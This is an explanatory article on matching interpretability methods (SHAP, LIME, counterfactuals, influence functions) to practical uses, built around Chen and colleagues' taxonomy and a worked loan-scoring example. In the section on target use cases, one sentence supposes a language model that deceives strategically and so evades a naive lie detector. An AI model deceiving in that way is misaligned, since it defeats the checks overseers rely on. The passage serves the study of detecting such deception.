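# Matching interpretability methods to the uses people have for them

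## Why do interpretability methods need to be matched to uses?

Interpretability research, which many researchers call explainable AI, develops ways for people to understand what a machine learning model does and why. Its methods produce scores, pictures, rules or examples that describe a model's behaviour, and people use them for very different reasons. A developer may want to find a fault, a doctor to decide whether to rely on a diagnosis, and a bank customer to learn how to get a loan next time. A method that helps one of them may not help the others, and researchers have seldom checked which methods help which people. *Towards Connecting Use Cases and Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes listing methods by what they compute and purposes by what practitioners need, then establishing by experiment which methods serve which purposes.

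### Models, predictions and explanations

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each past loan is one example. The facts on file about the borrower, such as income, debt and number of late payments, are the input features, and whether the borrower repaid is the target. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the known targets. When the bank enters a new applicant's features, the trained model returns a prediction. Molnar's textbook chapter *Terminology* describes a prediction as a guess at the target. Models that take photographs or text as input usually have pixels or words as their features.

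Some models are small enough to read, but a neural network passes its input through many layers of multiplication by learned weights. Molnar notes in *Methods Overview* that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no human can follow from end to end. Developers therefore judge such a model mostly by its accuracy on test examples kept out of training, but a model can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Molnar's *Introduction* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language, and lists models with the same flaw. One separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and another, meant to detect whales in sound recordings, relied on artefacts in the audio files. Both had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but has no real connection to the task. This did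 not lower their test scores, presumably because the test examples contained the same pattern.

Here, "explanation" means whatever an interpretability method outputs about a model, but researchers do not all use the word that way. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) found little agreement on what counts as an explanation, and blamed this for a gap between the explanations that systems produce and the ones people need.

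A local explanation concerns a single prediction. It might score each feature of one loan application by how much it raised or lowered the prediction. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs. For example, a developer can shuffle the income figures among the applicants and measure how much the model's errors increase. A large increase means the model depends heavily on income.

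Most of the methods at issue are post-hoc, meaning they work on a model after training. The alternative is to restrict training to models that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms. These models also need a stated purpose, because they can still be misread. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a linear model may link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Someone who reads the vaccination weight on its own could draw the wrong conclusion.

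### Narrow scores and broad claims

A researcher with a new method needs a number to show that it works. For a saliency map, which shades the pixels of an image by their importance to the prediction, one common check is to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the prediction changes. A large change means the map has picked out pixels that affect the prediction. This check tests faithfulness, which is how well an explanation meets its own technical objective with respect to the model.

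The result is precise and worth having, but it doesn't support the researcher's further claim that the method will help people trust or debug their models, because the pixel test involved no person and no bug. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Position*. A saliency map of a mammogram may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist had already found, without helping the radiologist make a diagnosis or decide what to do next.

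Moshkovitz and colleagues also tried to measure how widespread the problem is. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining models, drawn from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 77% of the papers the researchers proposed a new method, and in 76% they demonstrated or discussed a concrete downstream benefit. They claimed to test faithfulness in 56% and included a user study in 11%. The team checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so any single percentage could be off by a fair margin, though hardly by enough to close the gap between faithfulness tests and user studies. Researchers who ran no user study may still have tested for usefulness on a simulated task.

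Other counts differ widely. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and counted 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, that reported a test with people. That figure is probably too low, because the team read a paper closely only if its title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and so missed user studies that the abstract described in other words or left out. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers from 2014 to 2020, found that about 20% included user studies and 33% had only anecdotal evidence. For the main conferences, a better guess is between a tenth and a fifth.

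People who use interpretability methods report trouble choosing and evaluating them. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty named trust among their goals, and 18 named debugging. Eighteen chose a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular, compared with 10 who cited rigorous research. Eight had not known which method to choose, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of the results.

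Yet 26 of the 34 found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. The survey cannot show whether they were right. People with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

### Lipton's critique

Lipton set out the underlying argument in 2016, shortly after the surge of new methods that Molnar dates to around 2015. Calculating a model's accuracy requires only its predictions and the right answers. According to the argument, anyone who has that score and still asks for an explanation must want something the score doesn't measure. For instance, an employer who is hiring cares about productivity, ethics and legality, but typically cannot optimise a model directly for ethics or legality.

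People want interpretability for different reasons. Lipton found five in the literature: trust, clues about cause and effect, confidence that a model will hold up in new conditions, information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Trust itself can mean several things. If it means confidence in the model's accuracy, a good test score is enough and an explanation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation might achieve that and serve no other purpose. If it means willingness to hand over control, the relevant questions are which cases the model gets wrong and whether a person would have got them right.

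Lipton illustrates the worry about new conditions with a well-known medical example from Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less of the care that had kept their death rate down.

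Existing methods did not match these motives. A saliency map describes only one image, and moving a single pixel may change the map greatly, so it is weak evidence of how the model will behave on other inputs. Someone who wants to contest an automated decision needs reasons they can check and a way to have the decision changed if those reasons are false, but Lipton found little published work that addressed this. There was also a risk that researchers who tuned explanations to satisfy an audience would, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

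Lipton concluded that authors who offer a post-hoc method should fix a clear objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it. Lipton analysed the literature and ran no experiment, but later critics repeatedly reached the same conclusion. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists the idea that explanation methods are "purpose-free" as the first of the field's misconceptions.

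Deep learning engineers found architectures that worked well before anyone had a theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject this as a precedent for developing interpretability methods before their uses are clear. They argue that the engineers could see from benchmark scores that their models were improving, whereas researchers on explanations have no clear signal of progress.

That reply is strong against methods that researchers offer to help practitioners, but weaker against exploratory work on how models work internally, which Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly exempt from their criticism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should judge its findings by the decisions they make possible, but it also defends exploration. Its example is a 2021 account of certain network layers as key-value memories. The account recommended no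 action, but other researchers later used it to develop ways of editing what a model has learned. So a method can reasonably start without a use, but once its developers claim one, they need to test that claim separately.

### Two lists and the gap between them

Lipton told authors to name an objective but left open which methods suit which objectives. Valerie Chen, Jeffrey Li, Joon Sik Kim, Gregory Plumb and Ameet Talwalkar took up that question and posted the first version of their paper in March 2021. A magazine version, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, appeared in *ACM Queue* at the end of that year and again in *Communications of the ACM* in August 2022. Its subtitle, "Moving from mythos to diagnostics", evidently refers to Lipton.

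The taxonomy has one list for practitioners, who ask which methods they can use to understand their model, and one for researchers, who ask which real-world problems their method can address. The top of the taxonomy lists eight technical objectives, the precise questions about a model that researchers build methods to answer. These range from which input features matter most to which training examples had the most influence, and each comes with a cluster of methods that address it most directly. The bottom lists use cases, the practical goals for which someone consults an explanation. These include debugging a model, promoting trust in it, supporting decisions that people and AI make together, assisting scientific discovery, and recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

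Researchers can turn a technical objective into a score and optimise a method for it, but they can often only test whether a method serves a use case. For example, they can check whether a method helps a developer find a certain kind of bug, but it is not obvious how to express that success as a quantity an algorithm can maximise. This partly explains the pattern in the conference papers, where researchers optimise what they can and hope the resulting methods will be useful.

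Chen and colleagues drew a cloud between the lists to represent links that research had mostly failed to establish. Each link would connect a technical objective with a use that its methods reliably serve. They call a method a diagnostic once testing has shown that it gives a reliable, specific insight for a stated use. In medicine, an X-ray can show a doctor a fracture, and it doesn't need to provide a general understanding of the patient's health to be useful. Statisticians already treat error bars and outlier tests this way, with fairly clear guidance on when to use them. Chen and colleagues regard an interpretability method as only a potential diagnostic until someone has tested it in the same way.

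Chen and colleagues deliberately lower the field's ambition. Critics had objected that explanations only provide facts or summary statistics about a model. Chen and colleagues accept that description and ask when such facts are useful. They doubt this can be answered for goals as broad as "debugging" or "trust", since each covers several technical problems in many settings. They recommend that researchers and practitioners first work together to narrow the goal until they can measure success, then choose and test methods.

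Chen and colleagues give three examples of how uses might be linked to methods. The developer of an object detector suspects that it recognises one object by relying on a second that often appears beside it, and so needs to know how a particular prediction changes when the second object is present or missing. A customer whom a bank has refused a loan needs to know which easy changes would lead to approval. A biologist has used an algorithm to group cells by their gene activity and wants to know whether the groups match known cell types. It may help the biologist to ask what changes in gene activity would move a whole group of cells to a chosen outcome. Each of these questions belongs to an existing cluster of methods. Chen and colleagues present the pairings as plausible candidates and offer no experiments to support them.

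With enough tested links, practitioners and researchers could both use the taxonomy as a reference. A practitioner could look up a use and find the methods with evidence that they work for it. A researcher with a new method could look up its technical objective and find the uses where similar methods had worked, along with the existing methods that the new one should outperform. In 2021, neither could do this. For example, the taxonomy listed debugging as a use but had no established methods for it.

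## What question does each kind of method answer?

Chen and colleagues first divide interpretability methods by whether their explanations consist of input features or training examples. Feature-based explanations come in three types: feature attribution scores the features, a counterfactual explanation changes them, and an approximation imitates the model with a simpler function of the features. Example-based explanations form only one type, sample importance, because researchers have studied them less. Each of the four types has a local and a global version, so the taxonomy has eight clusters.

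A technical objective leaves some choices open. To measure how much an applicant's income mattered, for example, researchers must decide which other income to compare it with. After making such choices, they can define a proxy metric, an automatic score for how well an explanation meets the objective. Because their developers made different choices, two methods from the same cluster can disagree without either being wrong.

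An invented loan model shows how much the answers can differ between clusters. Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

f(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁ − x₁² + x₂

where x₁ is the applicant's existing debt and x₂ is their savings, both in units of $10,000. Some debt raises the score, perhaps because it comes with a record of repayments, but beyond $20,000 more debt lowers it. The bank approves scores of 4.5 or more. An applicant with $30,000 of debt and $10,000 of savings scores 12 − 9 + 1 = 4, so the bank refuses the loan.

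### Feature attribution

Feature attribution measures how a prediction depends on whether a feature is present. Few models accept an input with a missing feature, so researchers usually represent absence with a baseline value, such as black for a pixel or the average for an income. They have to choose the baseline and define exactly what importance means.

The best-known definition of importance comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members and the prediction is the earnings. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the features to their real values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features have already switched, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

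φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their real values and the rest are absent. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the baseline is an applicant with no debt and no savings, who scores 0. Changing the baseline's debt to match the actual applicant's raises the score from 0 to 3 if debt is changed first, and from 1 to 4 if savings are changed first, so debt has a Shapley value of +3. The same calculation gives savings a value of +1. If the baseline applicant had $20,000 of debt instead, debt would have a value of −1. Both values for debt are correct, but they compare the applicant with different baselines.

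Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular method SHAP on this idea. SHAP replaces the single baseline with an average over the data, so v(S) becomes the output one would expect knowing only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee considered all explanations that consist of a starting amount plus one score per feature, and proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

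- The scores add up to the model's output.
- A missing feature gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The theorem settles which scores have these properties. It leaves open whether a refused applicant, or anyone else, needs scores that have them.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, since 30 features form more than a billion sets. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a linear regression to the results, weighted so that its coefficients approximate the Shapley values. It usually fills in values for the absent features as if they were independent of the known ones.

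Other methods define importance through gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each feature. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the feature's total change. For the loan applicant, it also gives +3 and +1. The proxy metrics for attribution mostly resemble the pixel test for saliency maps. Many global methods combine local scores over many inputs.

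### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the cheapest change to an input that would give a desired prediction, so the main choice is how to measure cost. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds the changed input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the cost of moving from x to x′. In practice, the algorithm searches for a good x′, raises λ to penalise missing the target more heavily, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The recommended cost adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by the feature's typical spread in the data. Costs of this kind tend to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to read.

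The loan applicant needs another half point. Solving 4x₁ − x₁² + 1 = 4.5 gives x₁ ≈ 2.71, so paying off about $2,900 of debt is enough. With savings alone, the applicant would need $5,000 more. If every dollar counts the same, the smallest change is to reduce the debt, even though debt has the highest Shapley value. The advice depends on how the changes are weighed. If a dollar of debt counts double, saving $5,000 is the smaller change. If the changes are measured by the sum of their squares, the best plan combines about $2,100 less debt with $1,300 more savings.

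In one test, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* used a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The counterfactuals described changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. When plain squared distance was used to measure the size of the changes, one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 would have needed a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. With the recommended distance measure, the same student would have needed an exam score of 34.9 and no change in grades. For two Black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part in the prediction.

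These calculations assume that changing one feature doesn't change the others. But if the loan applicant pays off debt out of savings, the score never rises above 4.25, however much they pay. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges this assumption and defends it by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors without such a model.

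Researchers commonly measure how often the proposed change alters the prediction, how difficult the change is to make, and how realistic it is. A global counterfactual is one change that works for a whole group, such as the groups of cells in the biologist's question.

### Approximation

An approximation summarises a model by imitating it in some region of inputs. The choices are the region and the family of simple functions that may do the imitating, such as short decision trees or linear formulas with few terms. The standard local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined as

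ξ(x) = argmin over g in G: L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

G is the family of simple functions, L measures how badly g imitates the model f, πₓ gives more weight to inputs near x, and Ω penalises complexity. To explain how a model classified a document, LIME deletes random words to create many variants, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. The formula can use only a few words. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

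Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of LIME. A model that labels sepia photographs as "retro" depends on the overall colour, so no formula based on the presence of patches can describe it. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no short linear formula will fit well, although LIME can measure and report how poorly it fits.

For the loan applicant, a line fitted evenly around $30,000 of debt has a slope of −2, so each extra $1,000 of debt lowers the score by about 0.2 points. A line fitted to all debts between zero and $30,000 has a slope of +1, because the score rises over most of that range. LIME's on-off representation gives a third answer. If "off" means zero, an unpenalised linear fit matches all four combinations of debt and savings exactly, with weights of 3 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. The results overlap because, as Lundberg and Lee showed,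 LIME and Kernel SHAP fit the same kind of formula. LIME gives more weight to variants that resemble the original, whereas Kernel SHAP gives more weight to sets that contain either very few features or nearly all of them.

The usual proxy metric for a local approximation is fidelity, or how well it predicts the model's outputs in the chosen neighbourhood. Global approximations include lists of if-then rules and shallow decision trees that imitate a neural network. For these, researchers also measure coverage, the number of inputs the explanation applies to.

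### Sample importance

Unlike the other clusters, sample importance methods need the training examples as well as the model. Nobody can work out from the loan formula alone which past borrowers shaped it, because different training data could have produced the same formula. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the two models, but this is far too slow to repeat for every example.

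Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics into machine learning. They ask how the trained parameters θ would shift if one example z counted slightly more in training. The answer is −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss (its prediction error) and H describes how the average training loss curves around θ. Koh and Liang then convert the shift into an effect on the loss at a test input:

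influence of z on z_test = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Deleting one of n examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so multiplying by −1/n estimates the effect of deletion.

The shortcut is only approximate, as a small example shows. Suppose a model predicts the same number for every input, and training on the targets 1, 2 and 6 sets that number to their mean, 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the third example is −3 and the curvature is 1, so its influence on the parameter is +3. The estimated effect of deleting it from the three examples is −3/3 = −1, which would lower the prediction to 2. Retraining on the other two examples gives 1.5. The estimate is off because the formula treats the deletion as a very small change, and the error shrinks as the training set grows.

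Koh and Liang tested the estimates on images of handwritten digits. They chose a test image that a simple linear classifier had got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained without each in turn. The estimates closely matched the changes that retraining produced. The theory assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is true of that classifier but not of most neural networks.

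Other researchers later found that the estimates often fail to predict what happens when a neural network is retrained without an example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the gap to three differences. Influence functions describe a network that continues from its current parameters instead of starting again, they include a term that keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, and they usually start from a network whose training stopped early. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates accurately answer a different question, which is how the trained network would change if one example counted less while its other predictions stayed roughly the same. That may be enough to find mislabelled examples, but it is a poor guide to what the network would have been like if it had never trained on the example.

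A global version estimates a training example's effect on the model's parameters, without using a test input. Chen and colleagues found no set of choices common to the methods in this cluster. The cluster's proxy metrics are closer to real uses than those of the other clusters, since researchers often corrupt some training examples and check whether the method finds them.

### Using one kind of explanation to answer another question

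People often take an explanation as the answer to a question from another cluster. Chen and colleagues call this cross-cluster adaptation and list the assumptions behind each pairing of the three feature-based types. The loan applicant's case shows how each can go wrong.

| Explanation | Question it stands in for | Result for the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Approximation | Read as a slope, +3 means that $1,000 more debt adds 0.3 points. It really subtracts 0.21. |
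| Attribution | Counterfactual | Resetting the feature with the highest score to its baseline means having no debt. The score falls from 4 to 1. |
| Approximation | Counterfactual | A slope of −2 suggests paying off $2,500. The score rises to only 4.44, and the bank still refuses. |
| Approximation | Attribution | A slope of −2 suggests that debt counted against the applicant. Compared with having no debt, it added 3 points. |
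| Counterfactual | Attribution | Only the debt changes, so savings seem not to matter. They contributed 1 point. |
| Counterfactual | Approximation | A single changed input gives one slope for debt, about −1.7, and none for savings. |

A plain saliency map gives the slope of the model's output with respect to each pixel at one image. People often read it as a picture of which pixels mattered most, which assumes that the slopes at that image also hold along the path to a distant baseline, such as an all-black image.

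Adaptation can still work. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its slope multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so you can calculate the slope from the attribution or the attribution from the slope. Some adaptations are also easy to check. Anyone who derives a change from an approximation can test it on the real model, as in the third row, to see whether the decision changes.

### What attribution scores can fail to reveal

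Several mathematical results show that the mistakes in the table reflect a general problem, not just a contrived formula. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, begin with an even simpler model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2, the maximum, and has a Shapley value of +2 because the average score is 0. Any change to x would lower this person's score, but they might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher x would help.

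Kumar and colleagues also describe a dilemma over the meaning of "absent". One option is to fill in missing features with values that typically accompany the known ones. A feature the model never uses can then receive credit because it carries information about one the model does use. An auditor looking for a stand-in for race may want this, but it will mislead someone asking what the model responds to. The other option is to fill in missing features independently, which gives unused features no credit but creates inputs that never occur, such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage. The model's outputs on such inputs may be arbitrary. Other researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP generates.

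Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values match intuition when a model simply adds up independent features. But they object to using Shapley values as a general measure of importance, and they recommend methods designed for specific uses.

Two further papers apply a stricter test, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases where a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many inputs.

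Whether such scores are errors depends on the question. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or savings, and an applicant has only a guarantor. The guarantor is enough for approval, so savings are irrelevant by this test. If all four combinations are equally common, savings still have a Shapley value of −1/8, because people without savings have a lower chance of approval on average. This value reasonably describes how the expected outcome shifts, but it is a bad answer for someone asking which facts were enough for approval.

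*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the broadest result, which covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

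The theorem concerns someone who sees the attributions and must decide which of two descriptions fits the model near an input, such as "more debt raises the score" or "more debt lowers it". Each description has a worst-case probability of a correct decision, which is the lowest probability across all the models that fit it. The two worst-case probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the same total that tossing a coin achieves.

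The proof works by altering the model far from the input. The loan formula and the much simpler x₁ + x₂ both give this applicant a score of 4 and Shapley values of +3 and +1, but more debt lowers the score under one and raises it under the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct such pairs for any two kinds of local behaviour. They assume that at least part of the baseline lies outside the local neighbourhood and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to vary freely outside it. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

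A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises in real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tables but were no better on images.

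The image result is less damaging than it seems, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature, whereas people reading a saliency map usually care about whole regions. The results for tables are more worrying, because table columns are the kind of feature a loan applicant or doctor would ask about.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses rankings of features that carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models can rank two such features in opposite orders. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same across these models and put every pair of features in order. If a bank retrains its model each month, the order of two similar features may change even when the predictions hardly do.

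### Disagreement between methods

For practitioners, these problems show up as contradictory explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The participants expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs, though not on the numbers themselves.

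Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

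Part of the disagreement probably arises because the methods answer different questions. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Methods from different pairs mostly disagreed. The first pair measures slopes near the input, while the second measures contributions relative to a baseline. Even in a linear model, a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of −3 has a slope of +2 and a contribution of −6 relative to a baseline of zero. This difference is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, which also tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

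Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen data scientists from universities and companies. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable level of agreement. This may reduce confusion for practitioners, but it changes the model and doesn't show which explanation suits their purpose. Two methods can also agree when neither answers the question someone has.

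### Querying the model directly

Someone with a precise question can often skip the explanation and run the model on altered inputs. The refused applicant, who wants to know whether to raise or lower their debt, needs only two queries. The score is 4.19 with $29,000 of debt and 3.79 with $31,000.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for the question of whether a model ignores a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Suppose the output can't change faster than a known rate L. A tester tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ of its current value. If the model ignores the feature, the test never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in that range, the chance of detecting it is

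1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the dependence about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features might matter only in combination. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect the dependence more than 90% of the time.

Queries also share some of the weaknesses of attribution. Changing one feature at a time can create unrealistic inputs, and the tester must still decide which changes to try. Queries also don't help measure sample importance, which would require retraining the model. However, they test the behaviour in question directly. Someone must first state that behaviour precisely, which Chen and colleagues also ask of anyone choosing a method.

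### Models that people can read

People use all of these methods to recover information about models that are too complex to read. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that people should avoid such models when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

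Rudin also argued that readable models can be as accurate as others, at least for tables of meaningful features. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the secret commercial formula that the defendant dataset is named after. The argument is weaker for photographs or raw text, where single pixels and words mean little and neural networks have been hard to match in accuracy.

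Chen and colleagues do not put readable models in a separate cluster. They argue that people should use and test an explanation the same way whether it comes from the model's own form or from a later analysis. Developers of readable models should therefore also say which technical objectives their models meet.

The loan formula supports both sides. It is short enough to read, so the Shapley values, the slope and the cheapest change can each be calculated exactly in a line or two of algebra. But the applicant still gets +3, −2 or "pay off $2,900", depending on the question, and the formula doesn't show which past borrowers shaped it.

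## How does "debug the model" become a question a method can answer?

The refused loan applicant had precise questions, such as whether more debt would raise or lower the score. A developer who wants to "debug the model" does not have one yet, and neither does someone pursuing another of the taxonomy's broad goals, such as trust or scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues warn that explanations may achieve only part of such a goal, or none of it. Each goal also covers several technical problems, so a method that helps with one may not help with the rest.

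These problems can differ widely even within scientific discovery. The biologist with groups of cells needs to know which genes separate one group from another. Orgad and colleagues describe a chess case in which researchers studied AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, to find new ideas that grandmasters could learn. There is little reason to expect one method to be good at finding both genes and chess ideas.

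What people need from debugging depends on their role. According to Orgad and colleagues, the developers who train a model may want to clean up its training data, so they need an analysis of individual examples. The engineers who build it into a product need explanations of its errors there. Researchers also define debugging differently. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify a model's reliance on biased evidence as a matter for "model validation". They reserve "model debugging" for wrong and unexpected predictions, such as those an attacker causes with deliberately altered inputs. Chen and colleagues, however, treat reliance on a spurious correlation as a bug.

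### Target use cases

Chen and colleagues call a goal a target use case once researchers and practitioners have narrowed it enough to measure success and failure. Like a technical objective, a target use case concerns one property of the model, but an algorithm often can't optimise for it directly.

Suppose the target use case is to tell whether a model relies on a certain spurious correlation. Researchers can build some models that do and some that don't, show people explanations of each, and count the correct judgements. But an algorithm explaining a new model can't calculate that count and adjust the explanation to raise it, because the count depends on how people read the explanation and on whether the model relies on the correlation, which nobody knows yet. The pixel test for saliency maps requires only the model and the map, so researchers optimise for scores of that kind instead.

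*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) requires researchers to supply a "use case label", the correct answer to each question they will ask users. If users have to predict the model's output for an input, the label is that output. If they have to say whether the output would rise when a certain feature rises, the label is yes or no. For the loan applicant, the label is no for debt and yes for savings.

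To test for faults in training data, researchers also need a "bug definition", a rule for damaging a dataset. One rule fills in a feature's missing values with the feature's average, which can bias the model towards that average. Users then have to say whether a model learned from damaged data. The answer is the same for every input to a given model, so a test needs many models, some trained on damaged data and some not.

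A measurable task can still be the wrong one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind chooses tasks, and suggests asking whether success on a task would convince you that you had made progress towards the larger goal. For example, a lie detector that only catches a language model when it writes "I should lie now" would score well on a test made of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

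### Where a bug can enter

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, divide debugging by the source of the fault. They define a bug as contamination in training or prediction that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. Two formulas describe the whole process:

training: θ* = argmin over θ: L(X, Y; θ)

prediction: y = f(x; θ*)

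Training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the loss L on the training inputs X and their labels Y. The trained model f then uses these parameters to make a prediction y for a new input x. A bug can enter through the training data, the model's parameters or the new input.

| Source of the fault | Part of the formulas | Example from Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | X or Y | Every bird appears against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, or a tenth of the labels are wrong. |
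| Model | θ* | A coding error resets some of the trained weights. |
| Input at test time | x | A network trained on birds and dogs receives a picture of clothing. |

Adebayo and colleagues created each of these faults on purpose, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. They also checked that the bird-and-dog network had learned to use the backgrounds. It distinguished skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animals.

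Developers need different information to diagnose each fault. A developer who suspects wrong labels needs to know which training examples to check. One who suspects an unfamiliar input needs to know how it differs from the training data. None of the taxonomy's four types of explanation measures that difference directly.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme covers only standard supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and may not suit bugs with several causes. Many spurious correlations arguably have two causes. The model learns a pattern from its training data, but this may do little harm until the model is used on inputs where the pattern no longer holds.

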